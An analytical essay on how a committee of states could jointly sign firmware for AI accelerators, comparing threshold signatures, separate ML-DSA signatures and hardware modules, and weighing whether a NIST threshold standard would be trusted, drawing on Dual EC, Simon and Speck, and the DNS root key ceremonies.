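The full report followed in three parts in April 2025. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and the other two parts, by Petrie and Aarne, cover the technology and its international uses.

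### A chip that counts signatures

The technical part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), contains the only worked-out procedure, a short piece of pseudocode. The chip stores a list of authorized signers and their public keys, along with the number of signatures it requires. When an update arrives, the chip hashes the firmware and checks the attached signatures one by one. It skips signatures from anyone who is not on the list or whom it has already counted. It accepts the update as soon as it has enough valid signatures.

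Suppose an update from a 5-of-7 committee arrives with two signatures from state 2, one from an outsider, and one each from states 1, 4, 5 and 6. The chip skips the duplicate and the outsider's signature, counts five valid ones and accepts the update. If state 6's signature were invalid, the chip would count only four and reject the update.

These are separate signatures, which NIST's 2020 roadmap excluded as trivial. Petrie and Aarne do not compare them with a threshold scheme, but separate keys make some features they want easier to provide. For example, they suggest that changes to the whole system could need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range. A chip that counts signatures can require a different number for each type of update. With a threshold scheme, the quorum is built into the shares, so the committee would need a second divided key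 for the smaller majority.

Petrie and Aarne also want states to be able to prove who approved an update. If each state has its own key, anyone can prove that a state approved an update by showing its signature. Proving that a state did not sign is harder, and they think it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the state's private key. They recommend quantum-resistant signatures.

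### Vetoes and expiry dates

The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes who would sign. In its basic arrangement, a small group of major states or blocs must all approve each update, and their public keys go into the chip during assembly.

They discuss quorum voting as an alternative but doubt that major states would accept it. The other members could pass a rule that slows down mainly one state's chips. On a 5-of-7 committee, a state would need three votes to block such a rule alone. (Aarne and Petrie put the number at n − k, which is two here, but the other five votes would then still be enough.)

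Expiry dates make a veto much more powerful. If the approvers cannot agree on the next update, every chip locks down when its current firmware expires. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware. But this group could agree to a stricter update in public, secretly sign an extension for the old version and keep using it in some of its data centers. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

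The seven-state committee would face the same pressure if it adopted expiry dates. If firmware expired after three months, three states could shut down every chip within that time by refusing to sign. Under a threshold scheme, the committee would need a second divided key with a lower quorum to allow extensions.

### Proposals with a single authority

Other proposals from 2024 put one organization in charge. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a security module that stops an AI chip from operating without up-to-date firmware and, where required, an operating license from the manufacturer or a regulator. The summary recommends that NIST lead a government working group on these mechanisms and create technical standards for them, but does not mention joint signing.

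A RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and others, published the same month, also considers licenses. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the RAND team suggests adapting the counters that already track computation on NVIDIA's H100 chip, so that a license could limit how much computation the chip performs. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licensing to existing chips through a firmware update, which the chips would accept only if the manufacturer had signed it.

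*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) comes closer to joint control. It mentions governance models that require "cryptographic consensus from multiple parties" before a chip may run, which could mean one threshold signature or several separate signatures. It mainly proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for a license. Ansari reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

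A threshold signature would suit this design well. The blocks check ECDSA signatures, and their public keys are in permanent memory. With a threshold scheme, each block would have to check only one signature, and the committee could change its members without changing the key in the chip. However, a quantum computer could break ECDSA, and nobody could replace the key in chips already sold.

Licenses could also require far more signatures than firmware does. If each license covered one chip for three months, a million chips would need about 11,000 licenses a day. States would then also have a use for the fast bulk signing that digital-asset firms want from threshold schemes.

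Work from 2026 has added requirements for signed code, but little on who should sign it. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for verifying a treaty are the least mature. A control in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require accelerators that handle protected model weights to run only signed code, including the small programs that make up each workload. It lets the organization choose the signers. A committee of states could hardly review every such program, so it would probably sign only the firmware that checks them.

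### What Caliptra checks

Manufacturers usually control which firmware current accelerators run. *Ascend-CC* (2024), for example, describes an AI accelerator that checks at startup whether its firmware was signed with the manufacturer's root key.

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks the first firmware to run. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, publishes it. According to Ansari, the flexHEG researchers recommend basing their second processor on either Caliptra or a similar project, OpenTitan. A CHIPS Alliance roadmap (2025) dates Caliptra 2.1 to September 2025.

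Both the manufacturer and the device's owner, such as a cloud company, must sign Caliptra's firmware. The manufacturer vouches that the firmware is genuine, and the owner authorizes the update. The specification gives the two signatures equal weight, so neither can replace the other. This is already a form of joint signing with separate keys, although the two parties have different roles.

A file called a manifest accompanies the firmware and contains the signatures. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the manufacturer's part of the manifest has room for a 96-byte ECDSA signature and a post-quantum signature, either LMS or ML-DSA-87. ML-DSA-87 is the largest version of ML-DSA and the one included in CNSA 2.0, the US list of algorithms for national security systems. The post-quantum field is 4,628 bytes long, one byte longer than an ML-DSA-87 signature.

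The chip stores only a 384-bit hash of the manufacturer's public keys, in fuses that the manufacturer can set only once. Other fuses let the manufacturer retire individual keys. In Caliptra 1, the hash covered four elliptic-curve keys and 32 LMS keys, so a manufacturer could later switch to a spare key but not add a new one.

A committee could take over the manufacturer's role on chips whose fuses are still blank. Its joint signatures would fit the existing fields, and the chip would need no new code. But the committee would have to sign with both ECDSA and a post-quantum scheme, so it would need to run two threshold protocols and protect two divided keys. The published data sizes for Mithril, the threshold ML-DSA scheme that best suits the committee, are for ML-DSA-44, so the committee would also need measurements for the larger version.

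Five separate ML-DSA-87 signatures would not fit in the manifest. To fit them, chipmakers would have to change the design, but the CHIPS Alliance intends them to use its reference code unmodified. The owner's signature is not a good substitute for the committee's, because the owner may be the company whose chips the states want to restrict.

OpenTitan would be harder to adapt to a threshold scheme because its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* requires support for a combination of ECDSA and SLH-DSA, the hash-based scheme whose signing is especially hard to divide among several parties. A committee using this design would have good reason to prefer separate signatures.

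### Three designs for seven states

The 5-of-7 committee could use a threshold scheme, separate signatures, or one whole key kept in a hardware security module that signs only after five of the seven states authorize it. The operators of the internet's domain name system protect its root key in a similar way.

With ML-DSA-87, the sizes in bytes are:

| Design | Signatures | Public keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
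| One threshold signature | 4,627 | 2,592 | 7,219 |
| Five separate signatures | 23,135 | 18,144 | 41,279 |
| One key in a hardware module | 4,627 | 2,592 | 7,219 |

Separate signatures add about 34 kilobytes to each update. If every state also made an ECDSA signature like Caliptra's, the five signatures would add another 480 bytes. The total is very small for an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, but it could be a problem for the first boot code, which has much less memory. Like Caliptra, the chip can permanently store a 48-byte hash of its list of public keys instead of all seven keys, and read the keys from the update.

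The designs differ more in other respects:

| | Threshold signature | Separate signatures | Hardware module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a key that can sign alone? | Nobody | Nobody | The module |
| Record of who signed | Only if the states keep one | In the update | In the module's log |
| Change of members | New shares, same public key | New list in every chip | New credentials for the module |
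| Protocols NIST has not approved | Joint signing and key generation | None | None |
| Change to a chip that checks one ML-DSA-87 signature | None | New code to count signatures | None |

#### Proof of approval

If the states wanted a record of who took part in a threshold signature, each of them would also have to sign with its own key. That would produce five separate signatures anyway, so the only benefit of the threshold protocol would be that the chip wouldn't have to count them.

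Separate signatures also make it easier to be sure that five states approved. An attacker that controls four states still needs a fifth signature, which only an honest state can make. This guarantee follows directly from the security of ordinary ML-DSA, but Mithril's proof does not establish it.

Signing is also simpler because each state can sign when it is ready, without exchanging messages with the others. A corrupt state can refuse to sign or send an invalid signature, but it cannot invalidate the other states' signatures. The committee can immediately see which signature is invalid and ask another state to sign.

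Old approvals could be used to install an abandoned update. If three states signed an update and then abandoned it because of a bug, anyone who kept their signatures would need only two more to install it, even years later. FROST reduces this risk because a partial signature works only with the others from the same signing run. With separate signatures, the states could put an expiry date in the firmware.

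Separate signatures can also show what each party is approving. *Supporting Multiparty Signing over Named Data Networking* (2021) gives the example of a firmware upgrade for equipment at a solar site. The manufacturer certifies the upgrade's quality, the operators confirm that they know the equipment will be offline, and the owner accepts that the site may produce less power. Counting three signatures would not show whether all three roles were represented.

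#### Changing the members

Suppose state 8 replaces state 7. With separate signatures, five of the old members sign an update that gives the chip a new list of members. A chip that has been in a warehouse still has the old list. If it then receives an update signed by states 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, it recognizes only four of the signers and rejects the update. The chip has to install the membership change first, and until then it still accepts state 7's signature.

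With a threshold scheme, a chip in a warehouse needs no update when the committee's membership changes, but five states that secretly kept their old key shares could still sign updates for every chip. With separate keys, a state that has left the committee loses its vote on each chip that installs the new list of keys.

With a hardware module, replacing a member state means withdrawing its credentials and issuing new ones to another state. The chips do not change. The departing state has no key share to keep, but it could still have a copy of the key if it ever hosted the module or a backup.

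#### Where to put the module

Like Shamir's check-signing machine, the hardware module has the whole key in one place. Its advantage is that it can sign with the standard algorithm, which laboratories already know how to test. Thales advertises modules with FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for protecting the keys that sign Caliptra firmware.

But the module has to be in some country, whose government could seize it or try to extract the key. Petrie and colleagues write in the flexHEG interim report that existing secure enclosures are very complicated to get around, but that it is unclear how difficult this would be for a nation-state. A second module in another country would help if the first country refused access, but it would also give a second government a chance to steal the whole key.

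A hardware module may be good enough for allies who trust the host, but rival states would probably prefer a design that never puts the whole key in any one country.

#### New chips and old ones

The case for a threshold scheme is strongest for chips whose permanent code checks only one signature. Chipmakers could include code for counting signatures in a new design, and FlexHEG would require much larger changes anyway. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to leading accelerators and replacing older chips in frontier AI development with them would take 3.7 to 7.9 years.

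States that commissioned a new chip could therefore use separate ML-DSA signatures without waiting for a threshold standard. Chips already sold accept updates signed with the manufacturer's key, so the manufacturer could add the counting code in one update and remove it in a later one. Dividing that key would not solve this, because the manufacturer might keep a copy of the whole key.

### What the states have to trust

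A threshold standard would cover only part of what the states rely on:

| What the states rely on | Example of a failure | Would a threshold standard cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification algorithm | Someone finds a way to forge ML-DSA signatures | No, FIPS 204 already specifies it |
| Joint protocol | A corrupt state learns the others' shares | Yes |
| Code | A state's software reuses a nonce | Partly, by giving laboratories something to test against |
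| Members | Five states conspire | No |
| Chip | An attacker bypasses the signature check | No |
| Firmware content | All seven states overlook a flaw | No |

If the states used separate signatures, they would not need the joint protocol, but they would still depend on everything else in the table. The code for counting signatures would also need its own review.

An attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to get past its signature check without forging a signature. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage as the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, no matter how many states were supposed to sign.

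The states also need to know which firmware is running on chips in other countries. A chip can report this in a message signed with its own secret key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists some assumptions behind such reports, including that nobody learned the chip's root secret during manufacturing and that an attacker with physical access can't extract it cheaply. If either assumption fails, a chip running unauthorized firmware could report the approved version.

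The firmware itself also needs checking. Petrie and colleagues want it to be open source so that chip owners can compile updates themselves. Each state could also compile the source code and compare the result with the file it has been asked to sign. This would reveal code added after the review, but not a flaw in the source code that every reviewer had missed.

A firmware version keeps its valid signatures even if the states later find such a flaw in it. The chip therefore needs a version counter that can only go up, as in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. Once the counter has moved past the flawed version, the chip rejects that version, no matter how many states signed it.

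## Whether states would need a vetted threshold standard

States that jointly signed firmware with a threshold scheme would have to trust the protocol, and a standard is one way to get it checked. If NIST wrote the standard, every member of the 5-of-7 committee except the United States would be relying on a foreign government's agency. Governments have faced similar choices over a random number generator, two ciphers and the key that protects the internet's domain names. None of those cases involved AI chips, so applying them to the committee takes some inference.

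### A generator with a hidden key

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is an algorithm that stretches a small secret into a long series of random-looking numbers. NIST published it in June 2006 in SP 800-90, a guideline on random numbers. *Dual EC* (2015), by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, explains that whoever chose the algorithm's two constants, P and Q, could have picked values that let them predict its output.

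The generator keeps a secret internal number. At each step it uses Q to turn that number into an output and P to turn it into the next internal number. The toy arithmetic modulo 23 can show how this works, with Q = 2, P = 8 and a first internal number of 4:

| Step | Internal number | Output (2 to that power) | Next internal number (8 to that power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
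| 3 | 18 | 13 | 12 |

Suppose the designer picked P by computing 2^3 and remembers the 3. When the designer sees the first output, 16, they compute 16^3, which leaves a remainder of 2. That is the next internal number, because (2^4)^3 equals (2^3)^4, or 8^4. The designer can now predict the next outputs, 4 and 13, and all later ones.

Anyone can find the 3 when the numbers are this small. The real algorithm uses points on an elliptic curve, where finding the hidden number is as hard as computing a private key from a public one. It also drops 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities. Nobody has published the hidden number for the standard constants, so Bernstein and colleagues tested the attack with their own constants. Against one version of RSA Security's BSAFE library, they broke an encrypted web connection in less than three seconds using 16 processors.

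A signer who took nonces from such a generator could expose the signing key. The toy signature (4, 0) had the nonce 2 and the challenge 6, so an attacker who predicted the nonce could find the key, 7, by solving 0 = 2 + 6 × key. If all five signers in a threshold scheme used the same flawed generator, dividing the key would not protect it.

### How it became a standard

The constants came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, although the standard did not mention this. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST, who later worked on Haystack, asked a colleague on the project, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for a random private key. He wrote that Q could also be generated openly, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he could not discuss it publicly.

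The NSA was thus in the same position as a trusted dealer. Even if it had deleted the hidden number, it could not have proved this to anyone.

Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the US standards body ANSI in 2005, according to Kelsey. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to pass validation. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, told NIST that the outputs were biased. The obvious fix, releasing fewer bits at each step, would also have closed the back door, but NIST published the algorithm unchanged. Ferguson and Dan Shumow publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST kept the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the hidden number.

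Validation made matters worse. NIST had added instructions for generating new constants, but a product that followed them could not pass validation. One version of the OpenSSL library passed even though its self-test failed whenever someone configured it to use Dual EC.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times* and two other outlets reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the *Times*, leaked memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. Dozens of commercial libraries still offered Dual EC then, and RSA Security's BSAFE used it by default. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default.

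Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent account in 2014. He said the agency wanted the algorithm for its own use, expected nobody else to choose such a slow generator, and was happy for others to use their own constants. His account does not explain why validation required the NSA's constants. Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the agency on that rule.

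NIST first advised against using Dual EC in September 2013, more than seven years after its publication. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, NIST removed the algorithm from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015. In an explanation quoted in Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014), NIST cited its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm".

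### NIST's rules since 2016

NIST started a review of its own methods in November 2013 and took public comments on two drafts of new rules. It also received advice from a panel of outside experts, as NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, a project page, describes. The result was IR 7977 (NIST (2016)), whose rules would apply to any threshold standard or guideline that NIST wrote. Several of them answer specific failures in the Dual EC case:

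| Failure | Rule in IR 7977 |
|---|---|
| Users did not know where Q came from | Specifications of new algorithms must explain the origin of any constants |
| The standard did not credit the NSA | NIST names any agency whose employees designed an algorithm |
| NIST's public file of comments omitted critical papers | NIST posts and answers every comment it receives in response to a request on a draft |
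| Outsiders had too little part in the work | NIST asks for security proofs, publishes them and gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a guideline, or 90 on a new FIPS |

NIST's own staff have acknowledged the last failure. In the 2013 slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalled that US federal employees had done most of the work and that academic feedback was hard to get because the ANSI drafts were not public.

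A federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month, but NIST keeps the final decision on what goes into a standard. NIST promises to acknowledge the NSA's contributions, though the law may prevent it from naming the people who made them. A foreign government can therefore check a published protocol and its constants, but it must rely on NIST's account of what the agencies discuss in private.

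Two other provisions affect the firmware committee. NIST wants new work to have broad applicability "rather than simply fill a niche need", and joint signing by seven governments is a niche need. Digital-asset firms also want threshold standards, which broadens the demand, but NIST might then shape a standard around their needs. NIST also prefers to adopt a suitable standard from a voluntary standards body where one exists, so states could begin the work in such a body instead.

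### Allies against Simon and Speck

Dual EC was also part of an international standard. By 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had drafted its own standard for random number generators, without Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. The US objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO's final standard, published in 2005, contained Dual EC.

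ISO's members were more suspicious the next time, when the US proposed Simon and Speck in 2014. The NSA had designed these two cipher families for devices with little computing power. *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters report carried by iTnews, draws on interviews with a dozen current and former delegates and on their emails. The opponents' technical complaints were that the designers had not published peer-reviewed work on the ciphers, that industry had not adopted them, that there was no clear need for them, and that academics had partly succeeded in showing weaknesses.

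Many delegates did not trust the source of the ciphers. "I don't trust the designers," said Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate. Christian Wenzel-Benner of the German delegation wrote that all seven German experts were very concerned. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but he agreed that Dual EC had destroyed trust in US government participants.

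NSA officials replied that they had developed the ciphers to protect sensitive US government equipment and "firmly believe they are secure". They wanted government suppliers to use the ciphers, and thought an ISO standard would make this more likely. But Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, said there were probably legitimate questions about whether anyone needed them.

In October 2016, most individual delegates at a meeting in Abu Dhabi approved the ciphers, but the vote by country fell one short of the required two-thirds. In March 2017, the US delegation supplied a 22-page explanation of the design and dropped the weakest versions. The rest then advanced by a single vote, with Japan, Germany and Israel still opposed. Ashur and Luykx complained in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018) that the explanation left many questions open and that the NSA had consistently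 refused to detail its design decisions. ISO rejected the proposal in April 2018.

Although one ISO committee rejected Simon and Speck, another approved both ciphers for use in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods. ISO published those standards in November 2018, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Genorma, a catalog of standards, lists the Simon standard as confirmed in April 2024.

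The objectors, who included some of the closest US allies, blocked ciphers that nobody had fully broken. A rival state would probably ask for at least as much evidence before it let an American standard protect a shared firmware key.

But states do accept some NIST standards. ISO has adopted NIST's AES cipher, which Wi-Fi equipment around the world uses. Two Belgian cryptographers designed AES, and NIST selected it in an open competition. The threshold previews are closer in origin to AES than to Simon and Speck, since most come from named teams in several countries, although the Threshold Call is not a competition.

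### Chinese and Russian algorithms

Some governments prefer to have their own algorithms. China has a set for commercial use, including SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing. On 5 February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards (ICCS) began a search for successors, the Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program. Guilin Wang (2025) quoted the announcement on NIST's post-quantum forum the next day. It gives the threat of quantum computing as a reason for the program and invites proposals from around the world for public-key algorithms and hash functions, among others.

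The process looks much like NIST's. According to ICCS's *Introduction to the Next Generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program*, the institute will publish a list of finalists and a status report after each round. The institute also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms, so a foreign government would want to know who made any late changes and why.

The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* reports that experts interviewed by *New Scientist* think China may fear American back doors and wants to be self-reliant. This is outsiders' interpretation, and the announcement itself mentions only quantum computing and standardization.

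Researchers are less divided than their governments. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* credits Jintai Ding, who works at a university in China, as a co-inventor of ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for exchanging keys. A mostly Chinese team also reached the second round of NIST's process with another design. Chinese experts could therefore assess a NIST threshold scheme, whatever their government approved.

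Russia has proposed its own algorithm to ISO. *A Statement on Standardization*, by Dunkelman, Luykx and Perrin, notes that ISO was considering Kuznyechik, a cipher from the Russian security service FSB, at the same time as Simon and Speck. On a committee that included China, Russia and the US, each government might therefore prefer a different signature algorithm for the chips.

### The key at the root of the internet's names

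The domain name system translates names into network addresses. Computers can check its answers by following a chain of signatures that starts from a single root key. ICANN, a nonprofit in California, manages this key for the whole world.

Hardware modules hold the DNS root key whole, rather than in shares. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023) says that ICANN keeps the key at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet's technical community, and at least three must attend each ceremony. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key. ICANN holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between the two sites.

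The quorum depends on physical access. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) describes safes for the modules and separate safes for the officers' deposit boxes. Some staff members hold the combinations, and the administrator who runs the ceremony may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without a witness. The officers therefore cannot use the key without the staff, and the procedure is meant to stop the staff from using it without the officers.

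Anyone can watch the DNS root key ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides a recording of the 30 April 2026 ceremony, along with the agenda and other materials. The ceremony's purpose was to sign the working key for the third quarter and destroy two hardware modules. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community representative writes that having outsiders present helps build and maintain public trust in the system.

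ICANN relied on validated hardware as well as public witnesses. According to an April 2023 notice, reproduced in the forum thread *DNS security and key ceremonies*, ICANN chose its Keyper modules partly because they were the only viable ones at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest level. By the time of the notice, the manufacturer had just decided to stop making the modules, which could not export the key to another vendor's device.

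ICANN could respond by creating a new root key in different hardware, because the internet has a procedure for replacing the root key. If a firmware committee had one key in one vendor's module, and its chips stored the public key in permanent memory, that key would be harder to replace.

The root key shows that people in many countries will rely on a jointly controlled key without any standard for threshold signing. However, the officers do not represent governments, and both sites are in the US. Rival states might not accept those terms for a key that could change how their AI chips work. The hardware was also validated under an American standard, so the root key is not an example of trust without official approval.

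### Arguments for a standard

A standard would be useful mainly because errors in joint protocols are hard to see. A protocol can leak its key even though every signature it makes passes verification, as happens with the shortcut for deterministic EdDSA. Specialists also overlooked errors in two successive proofs for Sparkle. A government without such specialists would need someone it trusted to check the protocol.

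Dual EC shows why checking is needed, but also how badly a standards body can do it. In notes on a draft, Kelsey wrote that generators of this type were at the limit of his competence and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys", among others. Kelsey (2015) listed hiring more cryptographers and building closer links with academics among the changes at NIST. The people who found the flaws worked outside the government. The lesson for a committee is to ask who examined a protocol and whether they were independent of its designers, since being called a standard doesn't establish either.

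A more practical argument is that officials who buy signing equipment for a government usually need an approved list or specification to point to. NSA officials argued similarly for Simon and Speck, saying that an ISO standard would encourage companies to use the ciphers. ICANN's choice of the only viable Level 4 module also shows how much an official rating can influence a buyer.

The argument applies to some states more than others, because NIST's standards do not bind foreign governments. Approval can also push buyers toward a bad product, as it did when validation required the NSA's constants. A state that used separate ML-DSA signatures could buy equipment for an algorithm NIST has already approved.

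The last argument is that a common specification would let the states write their code separately, which would reduce the risk of a shared flaw. They could then test whether their programs could sign together.

This is a good reason to have a specification, but FROST already has a detailed public one that is not a government standard. Writing separate versions of the code also does not remove a flaw in the specification. Microsoft, RSA Security and the OpenSSL project each wrote their own version of Dual EC. Comparing the programs could have revealed that Microsoft had accidentally left out an update and that OpenSSL's version did not run. But all three contained the same back door, because it was in the specification.

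### Arguments against needing one

The chip only has to check an ordinary signature, because Brandão and Peralta require every N1 submission to produce one. A chipmaker would not need to know anything about the joint protocol.

This argument settles the question for the chipmaker, but the states still need to know that their protocol keeps the key divided. Users of Dual EC had a similar problem, because software that relied on it appeared to work normally even though anyone who knew the hidden number could predict its output.

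Separate signatures are a better argument against needing a threshold standard, because they remove the joint protocol. They could also help states that do not want to depend on one country's algorithm. Suppose four states sign with ML-DSA and three with a future Chinese standard. Someone with a secret method for breaking ML-DSA could forge only four signatures, one short of the quorum of five. Someone who could break the Chinese algorithm could forge only three. A back door in one algorithm would therefore not be enough by itself, though an attacker who also controlled a state that used the other algorithm might still reach five.

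This protection requires a second verifier in every chip, which makes the boot code longer and gives reviewers more to check. A single threshold key cannot provide it, and adding another key for a different algorithm would require a second joint protocol.

A third argument is that one government's approval may not persuade a rival. The best evidence for this is Simon and Speck, where the objections came from friendly countries, and the best evidence against it is AES. Acceptance seems to depend on whether outsiders can see who designed an algorithm, why they made each choice, and what happened when others tried to break it. A NIST threshold standard might do well in all three respects, but a state could still refuse it for political reasons.

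NIST's approval would probably be neither necessary nor sufficient for a rival, but it could remove a real obstacle to taking part for the US and countries that already follow NIST. The committee needs all its members to agree, so it may have to satisfy both groups.

### Substitutes for a NIST standard

An ISO standard would give more countries a vote. NIST commits in IR 7977 to consider offering its standards to such bodies, so a threshold scheme could go through both NIST and ISO. But ISO has many more members than the committee, and a country uninvolved with the chips could help block the scheme. An ISO standard can also contain one country's text almost unchanged, as happened with Dual EC. According to Bernstein and colleagues, ISO and ANSI charge enough for their standards to discourage public evaluation, so the committee would want any ISO text on joint signing to be free to read.

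Parallel national reviews would not require any state to trust a foreign agency. Each of the seven could give the same specification to its own experts and refuse to sign until they were satisfied. But a reviewer who finds a flaw may have a reason to keep quiet about it. Two employees of the company Certicom found the Dual EC attack by January 2005 and apparently did not report it to ANSI, although they took part in its discussions. An intelligence agency that discovered how to steal the committee's key would have an even stronger reason to stay silent. Publishing the reviews would help, but a state could leave something out, so national reviews should not be the only check.

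The other substitute is open work by researchers independent of the seven governments. They would publish a specification with a proof, other teams would try to break it, and at least two groups would each write their own code from it. This would address most of the technical complaints about Simon and Speck. It would also take time, given what happened to the proofs for Sparkle, and someone would have to decide when the scrutiny was sufficient. A committee could agree in advance, for example, that a protocol must survive five years of public analysis before any chip depends on it.

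The specifications and code that NIST requires in the Threshold Call's packages should provide much of the material for such a review. States could begin their own analysis as soon as the packages are public, without waiting for NIST to recommend a scheme.
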